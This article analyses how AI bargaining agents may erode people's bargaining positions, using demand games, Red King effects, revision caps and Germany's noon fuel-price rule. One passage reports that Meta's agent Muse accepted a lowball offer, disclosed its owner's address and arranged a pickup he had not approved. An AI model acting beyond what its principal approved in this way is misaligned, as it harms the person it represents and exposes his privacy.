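# Designing AI agents' adaptation rates and fixed fair-division rules to protect human bargaining positions

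## What a bargaining position is and how AI agents can weaken it

Bargaining is how two sides that would both gain from a deal settle how to share the gain. People bargain over used goods, rents, wages and supply contracts, and some now leave this to AI agents. An AI agent here is software that runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from large amounts of text to hold a conversation. The agent reads the other side's messages, chooses an offer and sends it, often without a person approving each step. Several such agents are in commercial use. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) mentions that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate low-value contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that the agent FishBargain haggles for individual sellers on Xianyu, a large Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods.

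One bad deal with such an agent does a person little harm, but repetition is a larger worry. An agent can hold the same kind of conversation thousands of times, and people come to expect the terms that usually result. If those terms favour the agent's owner, a person who later asks for more will mostly get no deal, and so has good reason to stop asking. Designers can build rules into agents to prevent this, and regulators can require such rules. Judging whether a rule would work requires a few ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

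### Dividing a surplus of €100

Suppose a person would pay up to €500 for a used laptop, and the seller's AI agent would accept as little as €400. Any price in between leaves both sides better off than no sale. Their combined gain from a sale, called the *surplus*, is €100, and the price determines how it is split. At €450 each side gains €50, while at €460 the buyer gains €40 and the seller €60.

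Each side's *fallback* is what it gets if there is no deal (game theorists call this the disagreement point). The limits of €500 and €400 already reflect the two fallbacks, so a change in either fallback moves the price. If the buyer finds an identical laptop elsewhere for €470, she will pay no more than that, so the surplus shrinks to €70 and an even split puts the price at €435. If instead another customer offers the seller €440, the surplus is €60 and an even split puts the price at €470.

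The *principal* is the person or firm on whose behalf an agent bargains, here the seller. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), an economic overview of markets with AI agents, uses the word for anyone who deploys an agent, including a shopper with an assistant and a platform with a sales bot. A side's *best response* is the action that gives it the largest gain, given what the other side is doing. If the agent will not go below €460 whatever the buyer writes, her best response is to pay €460, because she gains €40 by buying and nothing by refusing.

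A side's *bargaining position* is the share of the surplus it can expect, given its fallback, information, skill and the prevailing convention. Convention can keep a person's share low even when she is as skilled and well informed as the other side.

### Why an unequal split can last

The standard model here is the Nash demand game, which the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1950. Both sides name the part of the surplus they want. If the two demands fit within the €100, each side gets what it demanded. If they exceed it, there is no sale and both get nothing. With only three possible demands, the laptop game looks like this (the buyer's gain comes first in each cell, then the seller's):

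| | Agent demands €40 | Agent demands €50 | Agent demands €60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyer demands €40** | 40, 40 | 40, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **Buyer demands €50** | 50, 40 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| **Buyer demands €60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The table simplifies real haggling but is enough to show the problem. When both sides demand €40, for instance, the game leaves €20 unclaimed, whereas a real price would give that money to somebody. If the agent demands €60, the buyer gets €40 by demanding €40 and nothing by demanding more. If the agent demands €50, her best response is €50, and if it demands €40, her best response is €60. The same holds for the agent when it responds to the buyer. So three outcomes, 40/60, 50/50 and 60/40, are stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing only its own demand. A *convention* is a stable division that both sides have come to expect.

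Which of the three divisions becomes the convention depends on history, because the payoffs alone don't single one out. Suppose a buyer remembers ten earlier agents, of which seven demanded €50 and three demanded €60. If she demands €50, she gets a deal seven times in ten and earns €35 on average. She does better by demanding €40, which always gets her a deal. Had only one of the ten agents demanded €60, demanding €50 would have earned her €45 on average, and she would have stuck to it. She does better by switching to €40 once more than two in ten agents demand €60. Once enough buyers have dropped to €40, every agent does best by demanding €60, and the convention moves from 50/50 to 40/60 even though most agents never pushed for it. Likewise, if three in ten buyers held out for €60, agents that respond to experience would drop to €40.

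Simulations support this, though they model stylised human groups, not AI agents. *The Cultural Red King Effect* (O'Connor, 2017) models two groups whose members start with random demands, remember the last few demands they met from the other group, and play the best response to them. In one set of 10,000 runs, with demands equivalent to 45, 50 and 55 out of 100, every run settled into one of the three conventions and stayed there. When players made occasional mistakes, a group could drift from one convention to another, but this was very unlikely once a convention had formed if the error rate was reasonably low.

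*Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) reports that the even split is more likely to emerge than the unequal ones in a version of the game with demands of 3, 5 and 7 out of 10. In O'Connor's simulations, groups settled on the even split more often when the unequal demands were far apart, such as 20 and 80, than when they were close to even. A convention that costs each laptop buyer €5 or €10 is therefore a more plausible danger than one that costs her €30.

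### Where an agent can adapt

The *adaptation rate* is how quickly a side changes its demands in response to what the other side does. In the example of the ten remembered agents, the buyer lost ground because she revised her demand and the agents did not. Some models produce this kind of Red King effect, in which the slower-adapting side ends with the larger share, but others produce a Red Queen effect, in which the faster-adapting side does.

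An AI agent can adapt at three levels. Within a conversation, it can change its price from one message to the next. In *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025), one component extracts the buyer's latest offer from the chat, another chooses a move such as a counter-offer or a refusal, and the system then draws a new price from a range that reflects the buyer's offer and the seller's bottom price. Across conversations, an agent can adapt without any change to the model if its operator stores the results of earlier sales and gives them to the model at the start of the next one. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) presents a method that improves a buyer's agent this way, by giving it a written assessment of its bargaining. Between versions, the developer can retrain or replace the model, which changes every agent that runs on it at once. The effect can be large.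 When Liang and Xu had models from Alibaba's Qwen family bargain against copies of themselves, the buyer's share of the surplus ranged from 53 to 91 percent depending on the model.

### Four sources of human disadvantage

Speed is easy to confuse with three other reasons a person may do badly against an agent: skill, information and a weak fallback. Each calls for a different remedy.

A disadvantage of *speed* comes from the difference in adaptation rates alone, so it would remain even if the buyer and the agent were equally persuasive and knew the same facts. The buyer can lose by adapting either too quickly or too slowly, since they may concede too early to an agent that holds its position, or notice too late that sellers will now accept less.

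*Skill* is the ability to get a better result from the same facts. For each message, FishBargain randomly picks one of the persuasive techniques that its developers drew from real negotiations. These include jokes, complaints, comparisons with other products, and warnings that the item may soon sell. In Kong and colleagues' evaluation, the full system closed a deal in 69.3 percent of conversations, against 55.3 percent for a baseline without the added components. These rates measure how often the system reached agreement, not who got the surplus.

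The available evidence on shares comes from experiments in which agents bargain with each other. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found that users with less capable agents lose significant sums to users with stronger ones. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations over a simulated supply contract. When they replaced the buyer's model, GPT-5.2, with the weaker GPT-5-mini and left the seller's unchanged, the buyer's share fell modestly, from 37.9 to 35.2 percent. Differences between companies' models were often larger and did not follow capability. One of the most capable Qwen models, for example, kept only 27 percent of the surplus when it sold to other companies' agents. No humans negotiated in either study, so it is only a reasonable guess that an unpractised person would fare like a weak agent.

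*Information* matters even between equally skilled sides. Suppose the seller's agent has the true floor of €400 and the buyer does not. If she believes the floor is €440, she thinks the surplus is €60, proposes what she thinks is an even split, and pays €470. That is €20 more than she would pay under an even split of the true surplus, and she doesn't notice the loss. The agent's operator may also learn things about her. Shahidi and colleagues warn that firms can draw inferences from traces such as late-night browsing or vitamin purchases, and give the example of an employer that offers a lower salary to someone it believes is pregnant.

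A *weak fallback* means that the person has little to return to if talks fail. Time is often the reason. A buyer who walks away has to spend another evening searching, whereas an agent's principal pays only for computing power while the agent keeps haggling, and Shahidi and colleagues point out that computing power is getting cheaper. In classical bargaining theory, the more patient side gets a larger share. Liang and Xu found the same among LLM agents. The patience that the prompts assigned to each side accounted for 90 percent of the variation in shares that their experiment could explain. A firm can make its agent more patient by editing a prompt, but a buyer who needs a laptop by Monday can't wait longer.

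### Agents that face people and agents that represent them

An agent can also bargain for a person rather than against her, and the same product may do both in a single sale. In September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology YouTuber, let Meta's agent Muse deal with buyers for a keyboard he had listed on Facebook Marketplace for CA$15. According to his account and screenshots, which NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* summarises, Muse accepted a lowball offer, gave a buyer Robb's address and arranged an evening pickup that he had not approved. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, treated the episode as a question of privacy and access.

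Muse represented Robb but weakened Robb's bargaining position with the buyer. Robb had expected to approve any specific offer, but SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* (2026) later reported that Robb had chosen "Allow Always" when Muse asked for permission to send messages. The buyer could not reliably tell which messages came from software. This is one anecdote about a cheap keyboard, and the screenshots do not explain why the agent acted as it did. Still, it shows a difficulty for any rule that tells agents to be lenient with humans, because there was a human on each side and a lower price for the buyer meant less money for Robb.

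### Three design rules and an alternative

Three design choices could protect people who bargain with AI agents. A *fixed-split rule* makes the agent offer or accept a set division, such as 50/50, whatever the other side does. A *revision cap* limits how often, how far or in which direction the agent may change its terms or strategy. For example, it might let the agent lower its price during a conversation but never raise it. An *accommodating agent* concedes more to humans than its principal's interest alone would require. It might sell the laptop for €430 when it could have held out for €450.

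None of the three rules fully addresses all four sources of disadvantage. The entries below follow from the rules' definitions, not from experiments.

| Source | Fixed-split rule | Revision cap | Accommodating agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Yes: the agent's split does not respond to the buyer | Yes: limits the agent's adaptation rate | Partly: concessions offset the loss |
| Skill | Yes, as far as the split goes | Slightly: fewer moves in which to use it | Partly: concessions offset the loss |
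| Information | Partly: the agent may misstate the surplus | Partly: slows the use of what the agent learns | Partly: concessions offset the loss |
| Weak fallback | No | No | Partly, if the agent can recognise it |

As the bottom row shows, a fixed-split rule divides only what the fallbacks leave over. If the seller really has another customer at €440, an agent with a 50/50 rule fully complies by charging €470. An agent that merely claims to have such a customer will also charge €470, and the buyer can't tell the two cases apart.

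The alternative is to leave sellers' agents unrestricted and give people agents of their own. Shahidi and colleagues argue that someone who buys a home once a decade bargains against professionals who do it daily, and that an agent drawing on millions of past transactions could give her the negotiating power of a frequent trader. An agent can also collect many quotes at once and may well find the identical laptop at €470, which makes this the only remedy here that improves the buyer's fallback.

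How much this helps depends on which agent a person gets. Liang and Xu note that in Project Deal, Anthropic's trial marketplace, more capable agents sold at higher prices and bought at lower prices than weaker ones. In their own experiment, the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 percent of negotiations, while the strongest tier never did. If good agents cost more, people with the weakest bargaining positions may end up with the agents least able to improve those positions.

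Platforms can also decide which agents to admit. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which the platform provides and which may steer users toward whatever suits the platform. Some platforms have started to restrict the agents that users bring. According to Maruccia's *eBay bans AI agents from shopping, but hints at future approved bots*, eBay's user agreement has, since 20 February 2026, barred AI agents from placing orders without human intervention unless eBay has given permission beforehand. eBay is also experimenting with its own shopping agents.

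## Working out whether fast or slow agents favour people

A revision cap slows an agent down, so it protects people only where a fast agent would have left them worse off. In some markets, a fast agent concedes before the people it bargains with do, and a cap there favours the agent's owner. A designer has to find out which case applies before capping an agent. A small model shows what to look for.

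### A worked example with two speeds

In this version of the laptop sale, each side can demand only €40 or €60 of the €100 surplus. A share *x* of human buyers and a share *y* of agents demand €60. A buyer who demands €40 still always gets it, while one who demands €60 gets it only from agents that demand €40, and so earns 60(1 − *y*) on average. Demanding €60 therefore earns her 20 − 60*y* more than demanding €40, which is a gain if fewer than a third of agents demand €60 and a loss if more than a third do. The same calculation applies to an agent facing buyers, with *x* in place of *y*.

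Suppose both sides drift toward whichever demand pays better. The usual way to write this down is the *replicator dynamic*, a model in which a strategy spreads faster the more it outperforms the average:

x' = s_h · x(1 − x)(20 − 60y)

y' = s_a · y(1 − y)(20 − 60x)

Here x' and y' are the changes per round, and s_h and s_a are the adaptation rates of humans and agents. Let s_h be 0.001 and s_a be 0.01, so agents adapt ten times faster than humans.

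At the start, half of the humans and half of the agents demand €60. Demanding €60 earns €30 on average, while demanding €40 earns a certain €40, so both sides begin to back down. In the first round, the share of agents demanding €60 falls by 2.5 percentage points and the share of humans by only 0.25. After seven or eight rounds, only a third of agents still demand €60, compared with 49 percent of humans. After that, €60 pays better for humans, and the share demanding it starts to climb. About half of the humans still demand €60, so the agents keep conceding. After 200 rounds, about 97 percent of humans demand €60 and almost no agents do. The humans gain this advantage because they adapt more slowly, which is known as the Red King effect.

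If a fifth of each side starts out demanding €60, that demand earns €48 on average, so more agents and humans adopt it. After about nine rounds, a third of agents demand €60, but only 21 percent of humans do. Demanding €60 is then no longer worthwhile for humans, so fewer of them do it, while the number of agents doing it keeps rising. Within 100 rounds, nearly every agent demands €60 and fewer than one human in twenty does, so this time the fast side wins, which is the Red Queen effect.

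Slowing the agents to a tenth of human speed reverses both results. When both shares start at one half, the share of humans demanding €60 falls to a third while 49 percent of agents still demand it, so the agents' share rises again and they end with €60. When both start at one fifth, the human share reaches a third first and the agents' share then falls. The same cap therefore leaves each buyer €20 worse off in the first market and €20 better off in the second. If the two speeds are equal, both shares move toward one third and stay there until a chance event pushes them away.

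So the result depends on who crosses the one-third mark first, and in which direction:

| Humans demanding €60 at the start | Agents demanding €60 at the start | Who ends with €60 |
|---|---|---|
| More than a third | More than a third | The side that falls to a third later, often the slower one |
| Fewer than a third | Fewer than a third | The side that rises to a third sooner, often the faster one |
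| More than a third | Fewer than a third | Humans, at any speed |
| Fewer than a third | More than a third | Agents, at any speed |

The word "often" is in the table because which side crosses first also depends on how near each side starts to the mark. Solving the two equations gives the exact rule that agents cross first if D(y)/s_a is smaller than D(x)/s_h. Here D(z) = ln(4 / (27z(1 − z)²)), which is zero at one third and grows as z moves away from it, so the rule compares each side's distance from the mark divided by its speed.

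Suppose 40 percent of humans and 60 percent of agents open with €60. Then D is 0.028 for the humans and 0.434 for the agents, so the agents back down first only if they adapt more than about 15 times as fast as the humans. Agents that adapt 20 times as fast would leave the humans with €60, but capping them at 10 times would leave the humans with €40.

The mark depends on how far apart the demands are. It falls to 18 percent with demands of €45 and €55, and rises to 75 percent with demands of €20 and €80. So when the possible divisions are close to even, opening demands are more likely to lie above the mark, where adapting slowly is an advantage.

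### What makes a side slow

*The Red King effect* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2003) concluded that when two species benefit from each other, the slower-evolving one is likely to get a disproportionate share of the benefits. By contrast, the Red Queen idea in biology, that fast evolution is an advantage, would give the larger share to the faster species. O'Connor explains the slower species' advantage with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two drivers race toward each other, and one visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver can still adapt and so has to swerve.

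Whether the faster or slower side does better depends on the payoffs, as in the laptop example. In Bergstrom and Lachmann's game, each species either insists on the arrangement it prefers or gives way. If only one insists, it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both insist, they get nothing, and if both give way, each gets *k*. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, restate the finding: the slower side gets its preferred outcome from more starting points when *k* is above 1, and the faster side does when *k* is below 1. At *k* = 1.5, giving way becomes the better choice once more than a third of the other side insists, the same threshold as with demands of €40 and €60. O'Connor maps that case with one side three times as fast, and more starting points lead to the outcome the slower side prefers.

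A cap on an AI agent's speed might limit how often it revises its demands or how strongly it reacts to a difference in results, and these limits need not have the same effect. Veller and colleagues separate the nearest biological equivalents, generation length and strength of selection. In the short run, both work in the direction that Bergstrom and Lachmann found. In the long run, rare random changes move the two populations from one convention to another. On that timescale, generation length has no effect on who does better in this game, and the effect of selection strength is reversed. The short-run results come from numerical runs with particular settings, and the long-run results assume that random changes are very rare. Even so, a designer should not assume that fewer revisions and weaker reactions are interchangeable.

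A long memory can also make a side slow to adapt. O'Connor describes a 1993 proof by the economist Peyton Young that, in a bargaining model with occasional mistakes, the group with the shorter memory ends up with less in the long run, because a short string of odd encounters is enough to change its demands. An operator who stores the results of 10,000 sales could run an agent that revises its demands after every sale but barely changes them, which makes it the slow side by Young's measure. A buyer who remembers only ten sales would change their demands much more easily.

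### How group size creates a speed difference

A speed difference can appear even if no one builds it in. Bruner (2017), in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, modelled a large group and a small group whose members were otherwise identical. Because minority members constantly meet majority members, who rarely meet them, the minority adapts to the majority much faster than the majority adapts to it. Bruner had the groups bargain by demanding 4, 5 or 6 out of 10. When the groups were the same size, nearly 60 percent of simulations ended in an even split, and the rest were divided equally between the two unequal outcomes. When the minority was 1 percent of the population, about 62 percent ended with the minority getting 4, and fewer than 7 percent with the minority getting 6.

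Sellers' agents are in some ways like Bruner's minority, because nearly everyone they bargain with is human, while a person deals with an agent only now and then. If the model carries over, agents would adapt faster than people even without clever software, and the gap would narrow as agents became common. With payoffs like Bruner's, that gap would favour people.

An agent that adapts faster than people would not favour them in every kind of negotiation. Bruner also simulated a game in which two people want to meet but prefer different cafés. When the minority made up 5 percent of the population, more than 64 percent of simulations settled on the minority's favourite café. The minority still adapted faster, but its best reply to the majority's opening behaviour was usually to insist on its own café.

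The effect also depends on how the two sides learn. Bruner found no effect under *myopic best response*, where in each period a fixed fraction of each group switches to the best response to the recent past, because the fraction is the same for both groups and so neither is faster. He adds that the effect would return if equal numbers revised, because that would be a larger share of the minority. The effect appears in O'Connor's best-response simulations because minority members meet the other group more often and so refresh their memories of it more often. A designer therefore learns little from knowing that an agent "plays its best response" until she also knows how often it revises compared with the people it faces.

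The minority's disadvantage also depends on both sides knowing whom they are dealing with. When the minority made up a quarter of Bruner's population, it was at a disadvantage only if people recognised each other's group correctly more than 95 percent of the time. Below that, the even split became overwhelmingly likely. A separate convention between humans and agents would presumably need similar recognition, which the buyer in the Muse episode lacked.

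### How human caution and suspicion change the result

In O'Connor's simulations, whether faster learning helped depended on the possible demands and on attitudes to risk. With three possible demands, the smaller, faster-learning group did worse when the lowest was 30 or more out of 100, and better when it was 10 or 20. The laptop model switches at a similar point, since the mark passes one half when the lower demand drops below €33. With nine possible demands, from 10 to 90, the faster group had a small advantage, but this reversed when O'Connor made everyone risk averse.

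Risk aversion means that a person gives up some expected gain for certainty. A firm that makes thousands of sales can ignore one failed negotiation, but a buyer who needs a laptop can't. If buyers value money by the formula O'Connor used and agents maximise their average gain, buyers do better with a safe €40 once 17 percent of agents demand €60, instead of 33 percent. In the market where a fifth of each side opened high, the share of agents demanding €60 is already above that threshold. Buyers start to concede in the first round and the agents end with €60 at any speed, so a cap on speed wouldn't help buyers there. O'Connor also cites evidence from Guiso and Paiella (2008) that people with fewer assets are more risk averse, which suggests that a cap may do least for the buyers who most need protection.

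Suspicion can raise people's opening demands. O'Connor ran simulations in which people who had never met the other group sometimes demanded the high amount on first contact. When the possible demands were 30, 50 and 70 and the majority made up 90 percent of the population, more suspicion raised the majority's chance of ending with 70 from 20 to about 85 percent. People who distrust sales bots and open with aggressive offers might likewise gain from an agent that adapts quickly. People used to accepting whatever a shop asks start with demands too low to gain this way, and whether slowing the agents can help them depends on the agents' opening demands.

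### Whether the effect appears among real people

Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, tested the prediction in 14 sessions, ten online and four in a laboratory. Each session had two people in a minority and six in a majority, and lasted 100 rounds. In every round the minority members played against randomly chosen majority members, so they played all 100 rounds while each majority member played about 33. Players could choose only 4 or 6 out of 10, the same game as the laptop example on a smaller scale. Participants did not know there were groups. They received a fixed $7 plus their average earnings from five randomly chosen rounds.

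In the first 20 rounds, the two groups' rates of choosing 4 differed by only 2 percentage points. In the last 20, the minority chose 4 in 69 percent of cases and the majority in 50 percent, though the difference was reversed in five of the 14 sessions. The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the experiment had only a 58 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, and Mohseni and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

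Many majority members never took full advantage of the minority's low demands. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that they were uncomfortable with unequal outcomes, or cautious. The incentive was also weak. If 69 percent of one's opponents choose 4, choosing 6 earns 4.14 on average, hardly more than the 4 guaranteed by choosing 4. An agent that maximises its principal's profit would have no such discomfort, and might exploit a small average gain that people forgo.

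The experiment supports the basic mechanism, that people who meet the other side more often can learn to accept less. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, since all the players were human. The experimenters also deliberately left out the even split because people in laboratories are strongly drawn to it. O'Connor describes a related experiment by the economist Edoardo Gallo, in which groups with fewer connections between their members did worse on average. That fits Young's point about memory, since better-connected players see a larger sample of past demands.

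### When a fast machine lets the human lead

Experiments with people and adaptive software point to a different benefit of speed. If software always switches immediately to its best response, a person can learn how it reacts and act as the *leader*, the side that moves first knowing how the other will respond. In the laptop game, a buyer can demand €60 and get it if the agent instantly accepts whatever her demand leaves it. If the agent reacts slowly, she sees what looks like a fixed demand and can only choose her best response to it.

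Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, measured this with 30 participants in each version of their task. Each participant moved a cursor to keep a circle on the screen as small as possible. The circle's size was her cost, which depended on both her cursor and a hidden action of the AI. The AI had its own cost and adjusted its action by gradient descent, repeatedly stepping in the direction that reduced that cost. Its adaptation rate was 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1. At 0 its action never changed, and at 1 it jumped straight to its best response.

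When the AI adapted slowly, play ended near the *Nash equilibrium*, where each side plays its best response to the other. As the AI sped up, play moved toward the outcome in which the human leads, and the human's cost fell. When participants saw a map of the costs around their cursor, play stayed nearer to the Nash equilibrium overall, and their cost rose at the middle rate of 0.01 before falling at faster ones. Isa and colleagues suggest that people trusted the map when they couldn't anticipate the AI. Showing people more about their own position does not automatically help them use a fast agent's predictability.

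This was a continuous game about costs, with no surplus to split and no option to walk away. The comparison with the slowest AI also makes slow agents look more favourable to people than they may be, because Isa and colleagues fixed that AI at its Nash action. A seller who can fix an agent's behaviour would more likely choose a demand that suits the seller, such as €60, which would make the agent the leader.

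### When the machine learns how people respond

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, show why speed alone doesn't protect people. They ran three online experiments in 2020 with 20 participants each, using a similar task with one action per side. In their first experiment, too, a faster machine moved play from the Nash equilibrium to the human-led outcome. The cost formulas they gave the two sides yield these values at the outcomes they predicted:

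| Outcome | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human leads | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each side correctly anticipates the other | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0.096 | 0 |

In this game, then, letting the human lead cuts her cost by 44 percent and costs the machine nothing.

In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people reacted to its actions and then chose its best policy given that estimate. People adapted too, and play moved toward the outcome in which each side anticipates the other. This shift left the humans better off and the machine worse off. The change in how the two sides responded to each other was statistically significant, but the change in their actions was not.

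In the third experiment, the machine learned how responsive it should be. It began by copying the person's action exactly. It then ran pairs of 20-second trials with slightly different degrees of responsiveness, compared its own costs in the two, and adjusted its responsiveness in the direction that lowered its cost. After ten such adjustments, play had moved close to the machine's optimum. According to the theory, if the machine always moves five elevenths as far as the person does, the person's best action is zero, which is also where the machine's cost is lowest. Participants therefore brought the machine's cost close to its minimum by continuing to minimise their own.

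At that outcome, people's losses are 20 percent higher than when they lead, though a third lower than at the Nash equilibrium. Other payoffs could make the 20 percent difference larger or smaller. The machine reacted to the person immediately throughout each trial, but the harmful learning happened slowly, between trials. A seller's operator could do something similar by having the agent answer every offer immediately, while adjusting after each batch of sales how many euros it concedes for each euro the buyer moves. A cap that only slowed the agent's replies within a conversation would not prevent this.

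All of these machines ran simple mathematical update rules and used no language model. The results show that the same human behaviour can lead to very different outcomes depending on what the software learns, but a designer can't use them to estimate how large the effect would be in a market for laptops.

### A test to run before setting a cap

A designer should first measure opening demands, either from the logs of early negotiations, before the two sides know much about each other, or from a small trial with new users. She needs the share of people and the share of agents that open above an even split, and the size of those demands, which sets the mark. She should also check the mark directly by showing people different mixtures of firm and flexible agents and noting when they begin to ask for less. If cautious buyers give way when only 17 percent of agents are firm, a calculation that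 assumes 33 percent will give the wrong answer.

The designer next needs to find out how the agent updates its behaviour. The operator's description may be incomplete, so it is safer to replay recorded conversations while changing only the other side's behaviour. If buyers suddenly hold out for lower prices, the agent might change its price within the conversation, after the next hundred sales, or only when the developer releases a new version. The designer should measure each of these rates separately, along with how much of its history the agent uses.

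She can then simulate the market with the agent at its present speed and at the capped speed. The two equations above are enough for a first look, but a more useful version would include the even split, the actual stakes and the number of counterparts each side meets. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, found in a biological model that unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can by themselves turn one effect into the other. Human adaptation rates will be the least certain input, so the simulation should cover a wide range of them. If people do better with the cap across the whole range, the case for capping is fairly strong. If the better speed for people changes within the range, only a pilot can settle the matter.

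A pilot should randomly assign whole markets, such as cities or product categories, to capped or uncapped agents. Assigning individual buyers would not work well, because a convention forms among people who meet the same agents and hear about each other's deals. The pilot should mainly compare the buyers' share of the surplus and the number of negotiations that fail, since a cap could give buyers who reach a deal a larger share while leaving more people without one.

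The pilot also has to last long enough. Mohseni and colleagues' experiment showed almost no difference between the groups in its first 20 rounds. The number of markets matters as much as the number of sales. Given the effect and variation that Mohseni and colleagues found, a similar experiment would need about 26 sessions, rather than 14, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, and a comparison between two sets of markets would usually need more. A new version of the underlying model may make different opening demands, so the designer should measure those again after every update and rerun the simulation if they have crossed the threshold.

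## Setting a limit on how often agents may revise their terms

If tests show that slower agents would help people in a given market, the designer still has to decide what to slow down and by how much. These choices matter because a limit that sounds protective can lead sellers to ask for more from the start. This may have happened at German petrol stations in 2026, in the closest thing so far to a large field test of a revision cap.

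### Five ways to slow an agent down

The simplest limit is a minimum interval between changes. If a seller's agent may change its terms only on Mondays, a buyer who asks for one quote a day can collect seven before the terms change, and knowing what a friend paid on Tuesday still helps her on Friday. With hourly changes, her first quote may be out of date before she gets the second. However, a minimum interval delays price cuts as well as increases.

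If the size of each change is limited, a buyer can work out the most she could lose by waiting. For example, if an agent may raise its price by at most €5 a week, a buyer who waits two weeks for her salary risks paying €10 more. But after ten such increases the price would be €50 higher, which is everything she would gain from an even split of a €100 surplus. Designers therefore also need to limit the total change over a longer period, such as a year.

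A one-way limit lets terms improve for the human at any time but worsen only at set times. Within a conversation, it stops the agent from withdrawing an offer or making it worse. Between conversations, it gives the buyer until a known date to think an offer over without losing it.

A freeze between announced versions covers the agent's strategy as well as its prices, so the operator may not change the model, its instructions or its stored results from earlier sales. The agent can still react to each offer, but it follows the same policy, so consumer groups can test it and publish advice that stays valid until the next version. A freeze would also have prevented the harmful learning in Chasnov and colleagues' third experiment, because the machine did that learning between trials. The operator does need permission to fix security faults during a freeze.

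The last option is a minimum age for the data the agent learns from. Suppose it may use only negotiations that ended at least 90 days ago. If buyers get anxious before Christmas and start to accept €460, the agent can't respond until the season is over. The delay also hurts buyers who begin to hold out for lower prices, because the agent will keep refusing them for three months. This cap helps least with planning, since the agent's terms can still change every day as older results become available.

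### Germany's noon rule

Germany combined a one-way limit with a minimum interval of one day. Since 1 April 2026, petrol stations may raise their prices only at noon but may cut them at any time. The government introduced the rule after the Iran war drove up fuel prices. Before the rule, stations changed their prices more than 20 times a day, and prices typically peaked seven or eight times a day.

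Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026) made the first evaluation, *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, for the research institutes ZEW and DICE. They used an interrupted time series, which meant estimating the level and trend of each station's margin before the change and looking for a break when it took effect. A station's margin is its price minus taxes, fees and the wholesale price. The data covered 14 days on either side of the change and, for petrol, about 14,700 stations.

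Petrol margins rose by about 6 cents a litre. The daily estimates peaked at roughly 8 cents in the first week and then settled slightly below 6. For diesel, the estimated rise was 2 to 3 cents, but diesel margins had varied so much before April that Jung and colleagues could not distinguish this from no effect. Small and independent stations raised their petrol margins most, and large chains raised theirs by about 0.8 cents less.

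The rule applied to every station at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Anything else that moved petrol margins at the start of April would look like an effect of the rule. Easter fell in the first week, for example, and Jung and colleagues think it may have contributed to the early peak. *Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy*, from the research institute RWI, used a different statistical model and found an effect of nearly 5 cents for petrol and no discernible effect for diesel. The petrol result is therefore less likely to be a product of one model's assumptions.

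The rule did make prices easier to predict. The seven or eight daily peaks became one. According to *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026), a report by Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prices jump by about 7.3 percent at noon and lose almost 80 percent of that increase by 6 p.m. A driver who would pay €1.90 a litre just before noon would pay about €2.04 just after noon and €1.93 at 6 p.m.

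This helps people who can choose when to buy, but it may leave others worse off than before. A motoring expert quoted in dpa-AFX's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026) put the gap between the day's highest and lowest diesel prices at 17 cents in September, more than before the rule. Rhein-Zeitung's *12-Uhr-Regel* reported that diesel in Koblenz averaged €2.13 shortly after 11 on a Wednesday morning and €2.38 an hour later.

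Andreas Mundt, the head of the competition authority, has objected that the ZEW and DICE study looked at prices but not at how much fuel people bought at each price. AFP's *Kartellamt* (2026) reports that he thinks many drivers may have switched to cheap hours and benefited. If enough did, the average price people paid could have fallen while the average posted price rose, but only hourly sales data could show whether this happened.

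Austria has had a similar rule since 2011, and the evidence on its effects there is mixed. Denter, who has modelled the German rule, cites a 2021 study by Becker and colleagues that found lower prices, especially for petrol. Jung and colleagues cite the same study, along with Fasoula and Schweikert (2020), as evidence of no clear effect on average prices. In Haucap and Müller's (2012) laboratory markets, the rule tended to raise prices and profits. Obradovits (2014) modelled two competing sellers and consumers who search for low prices, and showed that such a rule can harm consumers.

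Austria also shows drivers only the cheaper half of stations, so stations have a reason to compete for a place on the list, whereas Germany publishes every price. Jeromin (2026), in *Fuel Markets in Crisis*, notes that Austria's limit on price changes seems to have limited effects without a measure like this list. A regulator who caps how often AI agents revise their terms could likewise publish a list of the sellers whose agents leave buyers the largest share.

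Later assessments are broadly similar to earlier ones. According to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*, the federal government's first evaluation found that prices had become steadier but probably not lower. In September, the state of Schleswig-Holstein asked the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, to consider the rule's abolition, which the motoring club ADAC and independent stations also want. ZDFheute's *Tankrabatt, Polizeiarbeit, Kindergeld*, an overview of the chamber's decisions that week, mentions no decision on the rule.

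The rule was still in force in late November, when dpa-AFX published *Hessen verfolgt gut 10.000 Verdachtsfälle bei 12-Uhr-Tankregel*. By then the economics ministry had drafted a temporary price ceiling to start in January 2027. The law requires an evaluation of the noon rule after one year, but fuel tax cuts in May and June and from October to December will make the rule's effect harder to isolate.

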